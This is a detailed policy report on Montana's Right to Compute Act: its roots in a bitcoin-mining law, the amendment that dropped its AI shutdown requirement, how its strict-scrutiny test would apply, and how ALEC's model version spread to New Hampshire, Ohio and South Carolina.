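# The Right to Compute Act as model legislation, from Montana to other states

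## How Montana came to pass the first Right to Compute Act

In April 2025, Montana became the first US state to put a right to compute into law. Its Right to Compute Act lets state and local government restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing tools only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act also requires anyone who lets certain AI systems control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant or a water system, to write a risk management policy.

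Montana's Act is a statute, which a majority in each chamber of the legislature passes and the governor signs. A later legislature can amend or repeal it in the same way. A state constitution ranks above statutes. Courts refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with it, and changing it usually requires the approval of voters as well as legislators. New Hampshire legislators proposed a constitutional amendment on the right to compute in 2025, which would have gone to voters in November 2026 had the legislature approved it (Lee and Castro, 2025, *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*). Montana's Act relies on the state constitution without changing it. The legislature declared that the existing constitutional rights to property and free expression "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use computational resources, the Act's term for almost any hardware,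 software, network, algorithm or service that processes, stores or sends information.

The phrases "narrowly tailored" and "compelling government interest" come from strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply to a law. As MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains, courts generally reserve it for restrictions on the most fundamental rights, such as freedom of speech, and the government bears the burden of proof. Most economic regulation faces rational basis review instead, under which a law stands if any conceivable legitimate reason supports it. The judge may even supply a reason the legislature never gave, which is the main complaint in Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute*, a newsletter article in favour of the Act.

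A county might limit how many servers a resident may run at home. Under rational basis review, the ordinance survives if a judge can imagine it reducing noise or strain on the power lines, even if the county measured neither. Under strict scrutiny, the county has to show that the harm is serious, that the limit addresses it, and that a less restrictive rule, such as a noise cap, would not be enough.

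A model bill is a ready-made text that an organisation publishes for legislators in any state to introduce. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative membership body of state legislators and private-sector members, writes many of them. ALEC now has a model Right to Compute Act, which R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes as essentially identical to Montana's law. The state law came before the model, so the origin of the text has to be looked for in Montana.

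### From bitcoin mining to computing in general

The movement for a right to compute grew out of earlier campaigns over access to cryptography and, more recently, over cryptocurrency. In Montana the link to cryptocurrency is direct. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running many computers, which use a great deal of electricity, to secure the currency's shared ledger. In 2020 Missoula County adopted a zoning ordinance that required miners to buy or build renewable energy equal to their consumption, according to CoinDesk's *Montana Senate Passes Bill Protecting Crypto Miners* (2023). Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, complained that miners faced "discrimination at the local level", as quoted in Blockworks' *Montana Crypto Mining Bill Passes House, Headed to Governor’s Desk*. In 2023 he sponsored SB 178, a right-to-mine law. Such laws shield cryptocurrency mining from certain local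 rules, charges or zoning. CoinDesk reported that Satoshi Action Fund, a bitcoin advocacy group, helped draft SB 178. Missoula County took no position on the bill and said it did not expect any effect on its rules.

The Montana Legislature's *SB 178* (2023) limits how state and local governments may regulate and tax digital asset mining and payments. Cities and counties may not keep mining businesses out of industrial zones, impose requirements on them that they do not also impose on data centres, or prevent mining at home except through existing noise ordinances. The state's utility commission may not create a rate class that charges miners unduly discriminatory prices, and neither the state nor local governments may add a tax merely because someone pays in digital assets. Mining businesses already running when the law took effect may continue operating even if the zoning changes.

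According to Montana Free Press' *2023 Capitol Tracker* (2023), the House rejected SB 178 by 46 to 50 on 7 April, with 23 Republicans against, then passed it by 64 to 35 five days later. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 2 May.

Two years later, Zolnikov's Right to Compute Act again restricted state and local government, but it covered nearly all computing rather than just mining, and it used a general legal test instead of a list of prohibitions. A county official can read SB 178's list and know what it forbids. The general test reaches much further, but exactly how far will be uncertain until a court applies it.

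Zolnikov supports some technology regulation. He wrote Montana's 2023 consumer data privacy law. In 2025, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, he carried a bill that extended that law to companies holding data on 25,000 consumers, down from 50,000, and let the attorney general impose fines of up to $7,500 per violation. Another of his bills required companies to get express consent before collecting data from people's brains. Unlike the Right to Compute Act, which limits government, these measures put duties on businesses. The legislature as a whole also supported some regulation. MultiState counted 48 AI-related bills in the 2025 session, and those that passed included restrictions on election deepfakes and on the government's own use of AI to classify people.

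### Who wrote the text

The bill "emerged from the Frontier Institute", a free-market think tank in Montana, according to a Pluribus News article from early in the 2025 session, *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. Zolnikov sits on the institute's board. Kendall Cotton, its founder and chief executive, later discussed the Act's history and reach with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier in the podcast episode *Should AI Laws Be Subject To A Higher Standard?* (2026). Tanner Avery, the institute's policy director, was its most visible advocate for the bill. He told Pluribus News that the more than 600 state bills on AI in 2024 had helped prompt it. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which supports such laws, also credit the law to "Tanner Avery and the team at Frontier Institute".

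None of these accounts names who wrote the bill's text. The action history in LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), a copy of the legislature's own log, shows a drafter working on the bill from 23 September 2024, four months before it appeared, with legal review and editing in January. "Emerged from" could equally describe a finished text that the legislature's staff tidied up or an idea that they turned into statutory language. The Frontier Institute is therefore probably the source of the substance, but how much of the wording is its own remains unclear.

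Two other early advocates of a right to compute, Adam Thierer and Steve Cobb, probably did not write the Montana bill. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank in Washington, has argued for such a right for decades and loudly praised the bill, but he said he had no part in writing it. Cobb, a former New Hampshire resident who works for an AI startup, launched a right-to-compute website about a year before the Montana bill and has developed a model policy. Pluribus News connects his work to the New Hampshire amendment, whose sponsor got the idea from him, but not to Montana.

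The Montana Blockchain and Digital Innovation Task Force's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) list both Avery and Zolnikov as members. The minutes also record Avery describing the Act as a framework that uses strict scrutiny to balance the public benefits of AI against its possible harms.

### From introduction to signature

Zolnikov, the only sponsor of SB 212, introduced it on 24 January 2025. The Senate's Energy, Technology and Federal Relations Committee held a hearing on 30 January and approved an amended version on 25 February by 13 votes to 0. In Montana, the second reading is the main floor debate and vote, and the third reading is the final vote. The later votes are listed below, with the party breakdown from Olness and Dietrich (2025), *2025 Capitol Tracker*.

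| Date (2025) | Stage | Total | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Senate, second reading | 50–0 | 32–0 | 18–0 |
| 1 March | Senate, third reading | 50–0 | 32–0 | 18–0 |
| 21 March | House Business and Labor Committee | 20–0 | 12–0 | 8–0 |
| 27 March | House, second reading | 61–39 | 58–0 | 3–39 |
| 28 March | House, third reading | 61–38 | 58–0 | 3–38 |

Barkley and Chinault write that the Act passed with "broad bipartisan support". That is accurate for the Senate and both committees, but the House floor vote was close to a party-line split. All eight Democrats on the House committee backed the bill on 21 March, yet only three Democrats in the whole chamber voted for it six days later. At least five of the eight must have changed their minds, although the text had not changed. The roll calls do not record why. No Republican voted against the bill, although the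 party had split over the mining bill in 2023.

The bill reached the governor on 8 April. Gianforte signed it on 16 April, according to the legislature's log as reproduced by LegiScan, and the Act took effect that day because its text made it effective on approval. The state assigned it a chapter number, its place in the session's published volume, on 17 April. westernmt.news' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* puts the signing on "last Thursday", which would be 17 April, a day late.

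### What the Senate committee changed

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Zolnikov introduced it, allowed restrictions on computing only for a compelling government interest "in public health or safety". The final version sent to the governor, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), drops those words and defines the interest more broadly, as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. The government can therefore invoke a grave public interest unrelated to health or safety. The practical difference may be small, because the introduced bill already listed fraud and harmful deepfakes as health and safety interests, though they fit that category rather badly, and the final law keeps the same examples.

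For private operators, by contrast, the changes lightened duties. The introduced bill required any deployer (a person or organisation that uses an AI system) whose AI controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The deployer also had to adopt a risk management policy, test it and review it every year. The policy had to include a fallback mechanism and a backup plan so that the facility could keep running without the AI.

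The enrolled text replaces all of this with a duty to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan the operator has already made under federal requirements is enough. The duty also covers fewer systems than before, applying only to "critical" AI, which makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. MultiState pointed out that the Act does not define "consequential decision".

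The introduced bill also listed the ability to shut down an AI system at a critical facility as an example of a compelling government interest, so a later Montana law requiring a shutdown switch could have relied on the legislature's own statement that the interest was compelling. The enrolled text lists the risk management policy instead. Because the list is open-ended, a shutdown requirement could still pass the test, but its defenders would have to establish the compelling interest without that statement. The enrolled text also drops the word "fee" from the definition of the government actions that the Act covers, which may leave charges on computing outside the test.

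The Senate committee made all these changes in February, when it voted for the only amendment in the bill's action history. The Montana Legislature's amendment sheet lists Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, as the requester and Jason Mohr as the drafter. Zolnikov therefore asked to remove his own shutdown requirement. The sheet records no motive, but the request fits his complaint to Pluribus News that the rules other states were writing for AI were "unfair to business".

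Many descriptions of the law have missed the amendment. Soon after the signing, westernmt.news reported that the Act included "a shutdown mechanism and compulsory annual risk management reviews" and repeated the old limit to health or safety. In September 2025 Lee and Castro still wrote that operators must maintain a way for humans to take control in an emergency. MultiState had described the removal correctly within about a week of the signing. The bill's short title may have caused the confusion, because the legislature never updated it. LegiScan and the Montana Free Press tracker both still list SB 212 as a bill "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". The provision in force, Montana Code Annotated section 2-10-205, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only the policy, not a shutdown capability or an annual review.

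## What the Act says and how its legal test works

Montana's Act takes up seven short sections of the state code. Its strict test for restrictions on computing is a single sentence in Montana Code Annotated section 2-10-204, *Right to compute* (2025). No court appears to have applied that sentence yet, so the best guides to its meaning are the Act's definitions and Montana rulings on similar language.

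### The test, step by step

A court would first ask whether the restricted thing is a computational resource. It almost always will be, because Montana Code Annotated section 2-10-203, *Definitions* (2025), defines the term to include any digital or analog tool that helps anyone handle information. Laptops, chips, encryption, AI models and data centres all qualify. A paper notebook also fits the literal definition, but a judge would probably read it more narrowly in light of the listed examples, such as hardware, software, sensors and networks.

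The use must also be private and for a lawful purpose. "Privately" seems to exclude the government's own computers, so a state rule against officials using a chatbot at work would not have to pass the test. The Act does not define "lawful purposes". A phishing operation gets no protection because fraud was already a crime, but the phrase is harder to apply when the challenged rule is itself what makes the use unlawful.

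A "government action" is any law, ordinance, regulation, policy, permit or administrative practice that restricts the common or intended use of a computational resource by its owner or the owner's invitees. It can be taken by the state, a county, a city or a town, or any branch or office of these. The Act does not cover federal rules or private ones, such as a landlord's ban on servers. The word "invitees" may not cover people who rent computing over the internet. A cloud customer arguably uses the machine at the owner's invitation, but in property law an invitee is usually a visitor to someone's premises.

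The operative sentence also contains an awkward clause about restricting computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The clause may describe what every such restriction does, or it may be an extra condition that requires a challenger to first prove a violation of a constitutional right. The first reading is probably right, because under the second the Act would add almost nothing to the constitution.

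The government then has to identify a compelling interest. The Act lists four:

- ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI develops a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or abating common law nuisances created by the physical infrastructure of data centres

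The list is not exhaustive. A government that relies on one of the four listed interests does not have to argue that the interest is important enough, but it would have to persuade the judge of that for any other interest. Some entries are narrower than they look. The deepfake item concerns people who distribute the content with "actual knowledge" of its nature, which does not obviously include the company that built the image generator. A common law nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with neighbours' use of their land or with a right the public shares, so a data centre that raises everyone's electricity bill is probably not one.

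A restriction that serves a listed interest must still be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored. "Demonstrably" suggests a need for evidence, and narrow tailoring means that the rule should not restrict much harmless computing.

The Act does not assign the burden of proof. In constitutional cases over fundamental rights, Montana courts put it on the government. In the Montana Supreme Court's *Planned Parenthood v. State*, for example, the state had to show that three laws infringing the right to make one's own medical judgments were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it failed on all three. A court would probably apply the same rule to the Act, which uses the same terms.

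### Four versions of the text

ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* copies Montana's finding, operative sentence and list of interests almost word for word, with blanks for the state's name and the relevant articles of its constitution. It omits the requirement that AI operators at critical facilities write a risk management policy, but still lists such policies among the compelling interests. A state that enacts the model therefore does not impose this requirement, but already has a justification in the statute for adding it later.

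New Hampshire's HB 1124, *Relative to the right to compute* (New Hampshire General Court, 2026), also omits the duty. It adds the state constitution's right to privacy to the rights of property and free expression, and it replaces Montana's roundabout sentence with a direct prohibition that begins "No government entity shall restrict". The words "or otherwise infringe" make infringement of a person's rights an alternative ground for a challenge, which removes the uncertainty about Montana's "which infringes" clause. The bill defines "government action" but never uses the term, so the prohibition may cover any restriction by a public body, including a one-off decision.

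Ohio's HB 392 departs furthest from Montana's Act. The table uses the version of the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* that a House committee reported on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025).

| | Montana SB 212 | ALEC model | New Hampshire HB 1124 | Ohio HB 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rights named | Property, free expression | Property, free expression | Property, free expression, privacy | None |
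| Bodies covered | State and local government, including "any branch" | Same as Montana | Same as Montana | State agencies and political subdivisions, but not the General Assembly |
| Justification required | Demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Same as Montana | Same as Montana | Narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Listed interests | Four | Same four | Same four | Five |
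| Duty to write a risk policy | Yes, after deployment | No | No | Yes, before deployment or within a reasonable period after it |
| Express right to sue | No | No | No | No |

Ohio's test is somewhat easier for the government. The bill drops "demonstrably necessary" and treats an interest as compelling if the government cannot achieve it "without burdening" lawful computing, even if a less restrictive rule would serve it. The interest would fail Montana's test in that case, although Ohio's narrow tailoring requirement may restore much of that strictness. Ohio's bill is broader in other ways. It protects developing and deploying computational resources as well as using and possessing them, and it applies to rules that a government body merely "maintains", so it would also cover old local ordinances.

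The five Ohio interests are the reliable operation of critical infrastructure, fraud and deception, AI-generated content that harms minors and vulnerable people, public nuisances from computing infrastructure, and public employees' use of AI. Ohio's list lacks Montana's words "but is not limited to", which makes it easier to argue that the list is complete. The nuisance item originally covered "preventing and remediating" nuisances. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Amendment No. AM_136_1295* cut "preventing", and the reported bill reflects the change. An Ohio township that wants to act before a data centre opens would therefore have to rely on the general definition, whereas a Montana county can cite the list itself, which includes prevention.

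Ohio's drafters probably worked from Montana's law, either alongside ALEC's model or instead of it. Montana's section on risk policies cites an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard for AI, apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001. Ohio's bill has the same mistake, in a section that the ALEC model does not contain.

### A county noise limit

Suppose a Montana county caps a data centre's night-time noise at its property line. The building and its servers are computational resources, running them is lawful, and an ordinance is a government action. The owner still has to show that the cap restricts the centre's common or intended use. If a wall or quieter fans would bring the noise under the cap, the county can argue that every server can still run. If the owner can comply only by switching machines off, the cap clearly restricts the centre's use.

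The county would then invoke nuisance and produce sound measurements and complaints from neighbours. It should win, because the cap is about as narrow as such a rule can be. The cap applies only at night, starts near the level that disturbs sleep and does not depend on what the servers compute.

A complete halt to construction would be much harder to defend. In July 2026 Missoula County adopted interim zoning that stopped the building or expansion of data centres for a year, as Drew (2026) reported in *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*. The resolution cited noise, heat, air quality, water and energy, and the county's planning director called energy and water consumption the crux. Strain on the power supply is not obviously a common law nuisance, and a blanket halt also stops quiet centres that use little water.

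The county could answer that a temporary pause is the mildest way to protect residents while planners write better rules. It could also argue that zoning restricts land rather than computing, since nobody yet owns or uses an unbuilt data centre. Without the Act, the county would have to show much less, because under the Montana Supreme Court's *Cutone v. Anaconda Deer Lodge* (1980) a zoning ordinance is valid if it is rationally related to a permissible objective such as public safety. Drew's account of the Missoula debate mentions no objection based on the Act. The Montana Legislature's *Data Centers 101* (2026), a briefing for legislators the month before, still listed local permitting and land-use rules among those that apply to data centres.

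### A licence for large AI models

Suppose a Montana agency, acting under a general power over public safety, requires a licence to train any AI model above a compute threshold, meaning a stated amount of computation. The Act's test applies because training a model uses hardware and software, and the Act's definition of government action expressly includes permits.

The agency might say it wants to keep very capable models from helping someone build a biological weapon. That interest is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, and few judges would call the interest trivial. The agency could also quote the preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some powerful computing may pose "a high risk to public health and safety".

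The licence would probably be hardest to defend on tailoring. A threshold would cover a large, harmless weather model but miss a small model trained specifically on dangerous biology. The developer would propose milder rules, such as safety tests for models with relevant abilities or a duty to report large training runs, and the agency would have to show with evidence why those would not be enough. A simple reporting duty would be more likely to survive than a licence.

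### The same licence as a statute

If the legislature itself enacted the licence in 2027, the Act, read literally, would cover that too, because its definitions include any "law" and "any branch" of state government. But both measures would be statutes, and the later one prevails where they conflict. Montana Code Annotated section 1-2-110, *All Statutes Subject To Repeal* (2026), protects a statute from repeal only where the statute's own text provides for that, and the Right to Compute Act contains no such provision. The 2027 law could exempt its licence from the Act in one line. If it did not mention the Act, judges would try to reconcile the two and might read an unclear licensing provision narrowly, but they could not use the Act to defeat a licence that the legislature clearly intended.

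Montana went through something similar with medical marijuana, which voters legalised in 2004. In 2011 the legislature replaced that law with a far stricter one, which barred providers from taking payment for marijuana and limited each to three patients. Growers and patients sued, and in *Montana Cannabis Industry Ass'n v. State* (2012) the Montana Supreme Court held that the legislature could cut back the earlier law this far.

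The Act's limit to "lawful purposes" gives the legislature another way to avoid it. If a statute forbade training a large model without a licence, the state could argue that unlicensed training is unlawful and that the Act therefore doesn't protect it. Taken to its conclusion, this argument is circular, since every ban makes the banned activity unlawful, and the Act couldn't block even a town council's ban. A judge would probably avoid that result by disregarding the challenged restriction when deciding whether the purpose is lawful. That would help a company challenge an ordinance or an agency rule, but a later statute would still prevail over the Act.

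A constitutional right would bind the legislature. In Montana Code Annotated section 2-10-202, *Legislative findings* (2025), the legislature found that the constitutional rights to property and free expression already "embody" a right to compute. If Montana's courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny to the 2027 licence whether or not the Act existed. But courts decide what the constitution means, and a legislative finding can at most persuade them. The legislature's lawyers can attach a note to a bill that raises constitutional questions, but Olness and Dietrich list no such note for SB 212.

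The marijuana case is a discouraging precedent for the finding. The court said that laws that implicate a fundamental right face strict scrutiny, laws that affect a constitutional right outside the state's Declaration of Rights face an intermediate test, and all others face rational basis review. Property and free expression are in the Declaration, which helps the Act's supporters. But the court defined the rights at issue narrowly, holding that the right to pursue employment did not include a right to a particular job and the right to seek health did not include access to a particular drug. It sent the case back for rational basis review. A court could likewise accept that owning property is a fundamental right and still find no right to train a model of a particular size without regulation.

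The property right is also qualified. Article II, section 3, lists several rights, among them "pursuing life's basic necessities", and ends with the pursuit of safety, health and happiness "in all lawful ways". The court has read that last phrase as subjecting the rights to the state's police power, its general power to protect public health and welfare. It has applied the phrase to basic necessities, which come before property in the list, and to health, which comes after, so exempting property would be odd. Supporters could reply that the court also relied on marijuana being illegal under federal law, whereas computers are legal.

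Challengers can win under rational basis review. When the marijuana dispute returned to the Montana Supreme Court in *Mont. Cannabis Indus. Ass'n v. State* (2016), the court upheld most of the limits but struck down the ban on payment because it had no rational link to the legislature's aim. Challengers in some computing cases might also have a stronger claim based on free expression. A law against publishing certain software looks more like a restriction on speech than a licence requirement for large training runs does.

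Another bill from the 2025 session suggests that legislators did not think the property clause already required a strict test. The Montana Legislature's *Private Property Protection Act* (2025), or SB 146, stated in nearly the same words that the right to property "embodies the notion" of a fundamental right to use it. The bill would have required local land-use rules to meet the same test of necessity and narrow tailoring. Ambarian, in *Bill would restrict local zoning based on private property rights*, wrote that the bill was meant to make cities and counties meet a higher bar, which implies that existing law set a lower one. The Senate voted it down on 13 February, according to Plural Policy's *Creating the private property protection act* (2025). The Senate passed the Right to Compute Act on 1 March.

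The Act therefore has real force against agencies, counties and towns, which cannot override a state statute, but little against the legislature. Ohio's bill explicitly excludes the General Assembly from its definition of a state agency. It does not require the General Assembly to weigh the burdens of proposed laws, and it does not itself create a right to sue. Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute*, supportive testimony from a libertarian think tank, nonetheless credits the right with requiring the legislature to weigh those burdens and with giving innovators a means of redress.

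### Who could sue

Montana's Act does not create a right to sue. None of the seven sections in the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) provides for damages, legal fees or an official to enforce it. By contrast, a 2023 gun-rights law, Montana Code Annotated section 49-1-210, *Right to bear arms protected* (2025), requires the state to prove that a burden on the right is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. It also lets people raise a violation as a claim or a defence, and provides for injunctions, damages and attorney fees. SB 146 would have let owners sue and required the government to justify its actions by "clear and convincing evidence".

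Montana placed the Act in a chapter on agency actions that affect private property, beside an older law, the Private Property Assessment Act. The enrolled Act also makes the chapter's provisions apply to it, so it appears to borrow the older law's remedy. Montana Code Annotated section 2-10-105, *Impact Assessment* (2026), requires agencies to assess certain actions before taking them. If an agency skips the assessment, section 2-10-112, *Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2025), lets an affected owner sue to invalidate the action and recover attorney fees.

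Under the older law's definitions, little of this applies to computing. Section 2-10-103, *Definitions* (2025), defines private property as real property (land, buildings and water rights) and state agencies as those of the executive branch, and the actions covered concern land, water or other environmental matters. The law therefore does not protect servers or apply to counties. The owner of a data centre might use the remedy against a state environmental rule that amounted to taking the site, but could have done so before 2025.

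Anyone relying on the Act must therefore use the ordinary routes into court. A data centre owner could ask a judge to declare a county ordinance invalid, or raise the Act as a defence when the county tries to enforce the ordinance. A developer refused an AI licence could challenge the agency's rule. The Montana Supreme Court restated in March 2026, in *Montanans Against Irresponsible Densification, LLC v. State of Montana*, that a plaintiff must have a past, present or threatened injury to a property or civil right, and that winning the case would have to relieve that injury. An advocacy group that merely dislikes a rule would not meet this test. Plaintiffs would probably have to pay their own lawyers, which matters more to a person with a few servers at home than to a company planning a large campus.

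Montana's recent court disputes over data centres have depended on laws other than the Act. In 2026 residents of Yellowstone County and Butte-Silver Bow sought ballot initiatives that would require voters' approval for new data centres. Yellowstone's lawyers first doubted the initiative there because the state Supreme Court had ruled against a similar one on wind farms. Both disputes then centred on a signature deadline that legislators had changed in 2025, according to Drew (2026), in *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit*. A court upheld Yellowstone's decision to invalidate the petition there, while a judge in Butte temporarily stopped Butte-Silver Bow from rejecting signatures for missing the deadline. If such an initiative became law, a developer whose project the voters rejected would have a clear injury and an ordinance to challenge under the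 Act.

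## How the text spread and what became of the bills

ALEC adopted the Right to Compute Act as a model bill in July 2025, three months after Montana's governor signed the original. ALEC members approved it at their 52nd Annual Meeting in Indianapolis, and the board then finalised it along with 43 other policies. By mid-January 2026, legislators in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Carolina had introduced right-to-compute bills. None had become law by its last recorded action.

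The model came from ALEC's Communications and Technology Task Force, in which legislators work with private industry and policy experts. At the same meeting, ALEC adopted the Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act, which would forbid taxes that single out AI, including taxes on computing power. Montana's Act may not cover charges on computing, a gap the tax model would partly fill.

Another model bill from Indianapolis, the Private Property Restoration Act, would make courts review local zoning as strictly as restrictions on speech. Montana's Senate had voted down a similar bill, SB 146, that February. In 2026 ALEC added the Golden Girls Act, which would require limits on unrelated people sharing a home to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored". ALEC is therefore promoting much the same test for land and housing as for computers.

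ALEC did not change the Right to Compute Act at its 2026 meeting in Orlando. The technology task force's four models that year were all new, and one of them, the Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer Accord, deals with data centres. According to ALEC's summary, the accord opposes outright bans and moratoria on data centres but calls for the largest electricity users to bear the costs they cause. It is a statement of principles and does not add electricity bills to the Act's list of compelling interests. A county that restricted a data centre to protect ratepayers could quote ALEC in its defence, but the accord would give it no new legal basis for the restriction.

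### The campaign for the model

ALEC's main publication on the subject is a guide for legislators that presents seven model policies, with the Right to Compute Act first. Broadband Breakfast reported the guide's release on 2 March in *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). Morabito (2026), in *State AI Policy Toolkit*, writes that Montana's law "helped inspire" the model act and names data centres among what it would protect. He attributes ALEC's sense of urgency to the volume of AI legislation in 2025, when legislators introduced well over 1,000 bills and about 118 became law.

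Morabito notes that individuals, foundations, businesses and associations can all make tax-deductible gifts to ALEC. A technology company could therefore both donate to ALEC and take part in the task force that develops its model technology legislation. That is a reason to ask who wanted the Right to Compute Act, but it does not show that any company paid for it.

US tax law limits how much a charity such as ALEC may lobby, but ALEC Action, an affiliate in a different tax category, may lobby more freely. The two divided the work in New Hampshire. ALEC sent the House committee written testimony, *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute* (Morabito, 2026), which describes the bill as building on ALEC's model. ALEC Action wrote to the Senate committee three months later.

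The Abundance Institute began promoting the legislation to other states before ALEC did. In March 2025, while the Montana bill was still before the House, the institute's policy director, Taylor Barkley, published a newspaper commentary recommending that other states follow both the bill and New Hampshire's proposed amendment. He called the requirement for a way to return AI-run infrastructure to human control "a key feature" of the Montana bill, although the Senate committee had removed that requirement three weeks earlier. Barkley and his colleague Bryce Chinault later wrote an explainer for the State Policy Network, a national group of free-market think tanks. The explainer again associates Montana's law with human oversight requirements. Legislators in other states were therefore reading about a safeguard that neither the law nor ALEC's model contains.

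The explainer also shows how much the campaign relied on think tanks in each state. Besides the Frontier Institute in Montana, it names the Palmetto Promise Institute as an advocate of the South Carolina bill and points readers to testimony from the Buckeye Institute in Ohio.

Americans for Prosperity, the advocacy group founded by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, could promote the idea in many states at once. Its *AI Policy Reform Playbook* lists the Right to Compute Act first among its recommended bills and links to both Montana's law and the ALEC model. The group says it has supported the bill, and its Ohio branch testified in that state.

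### New Hampshire's amendment

Representatives Keith Ammon, Bob Lynn and Lex Berezhny made New Hampshire's first attempt on 9 January 2025, when they introduced a constitutional amendment, CACR 6, two weeks before Zolnikov introduced SB 212 in Montana. The New Hampshire General Court's *CACR 6* (2025) declares that the right of individuals to "freely access, use, and employ computation resources" shall not be infringed, and it forbids "discriminatory rates, restrictions, or limitations that unreasonably burden this right".

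The first sentence reads like an absolute guarantee, but the second implies that reasonable burdens are acceptable, which is a weaker standard than Montana's. The reference to discriminatory rates recalls right-to-mine laws such as Montana's SB 178, which protected bitcoin miners from unfair electricity prices.

An amendment in New Hampshire needs votes from three-fifths of the entire membership of each chamber, which is 240 votes in the 400-seat House. It then needs approval from two-thirds of the people who vote on the question at the election.

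The House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on CACR 6 in February 2025 and kept the proposal for further work. FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute* (2025) lists remote testimony from seven people, six of them opposed. In November the committee voted 17–0 to recommend that the House reject the proposal, and the House did so by voice vote on 7 January 2026.

On the day of that vote, Ammon's HB 1124, which would have created the right by statute, entered the House, and the House passed it two months later. Members may have supported the idea but preferred a statute, which they could amend later, to permanent wording in the constitution.

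### New Hampshire's statute

Ammon had four co-sponsors for HB 1124: Jeanine Notter, Vanessa Sheehan, Travis Corcoran and Katy Peternel. According to Barkley and Chinault, Ammon had an AI tool give audio testimony to the committee at a public hearing. The House Commerce and Consumer Affairs Committee approved the bill 15–0 on 3 March 2026, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 11 March.

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 21 April. In a letter dated the same day, *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), ALEC Action told senators that the House had approved it "unanimously". The official record does not confirm this, because the House passed the bill by voice vote, which produces no count. ALEC Action also wrote that New Hampshire would become the second state with such a law, after Montana.

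The committee instead voted 5–0 to refer the bill to interim study, which ends a bill for the session and sends it back to committee for study afterward. The Senate agreed by voice vote on 14 May. The docket of the New Hampshire General Court records the votes but not the senators' reasons. A committee may choose interim study because it wants more time or because it would rather not vote a bill down openly, and a unanimous vote is consistent with either. The proposal would have to return as a new bill in a later session to go any further.

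Public comment ran heavily against HB 1124, with 96 submissions opposed, 11 in favour and one neutral, according to the bill tracker of Cornerstone, a New Hampshire advocacy group. The tracker page, NH Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026), names the House committee but does not specify a hearing. If the submissions went to that committee, all 15 members who voted backed the bill despite them. Commenters are not a representative sample of the state's residents, but the count shows that opponents were paying attention to a rather technical bill.

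### Ohio, South Carolina and Idaho

Ohio's bill has lasted longest. Representatives Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou introduced HB 392 on 7 July 2025, shortly before ALEC's members met in Indianapolis. The date is another reason to think they worked mainly from Montana's law, though they could have seen a draft of the model.

The witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* (2025) shows that six outside groups testified in favour of the bill over the first four hearings: the Abundance Institute, the Buckeye Institute, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, Americans for Prosperity, the R Street Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. Reason Foundation and two other witnesses each registered as an "interested party" rather than a supporter. The only opponent was Helena Volzer of the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group.

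Supporters also tried to make the bill stricter. In the Abundance Institute's letter to the committee, *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), Barkley warned that Ohio's definition of a compelling interest was loose enough to let regulators justify broad restrictions. He asked the committee to use Montana's definition and suggested adding a section on how citizens and companies could dispute violations.

The committee took only a little of this advice. The bill as introduced in the Ohio General Assembly required a governmental interest "of the highest order". The committee added Montana's phrase "in protecting the public" but not Montana's requirement that less restrictive means be inadequate. The version it sent to the full House also has no section on disputes.

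The committee reported the bill on 10 June 2026, the day after its fifth hearing. In August the Ohio House of Representatives still listed it as awaiting House passage. The General Assembly's two-year term runs through the end of 2026, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses.

South Carolina's H. 4657 did not get as far. Representatives Brandon Guffey, Tommy Pope and Melissa Oremus sponsored it, and it went to the House Committee on Labor, Commerce and Industry in December 2025, before the session opened, according to the South Carolina General Assembly's record. In June, LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) still listed no action beyond the bill's introduction. Like Ohio's bill, it requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure under AI control. ALEC's model omits that duty, so South Carolina's sponsors also seem to have drawn on Montana's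 law. Of the three later statutory bills, only New Hampshire's omits the duty, as ALEC's model does.

| Measure | Introduced | Last recorded action | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
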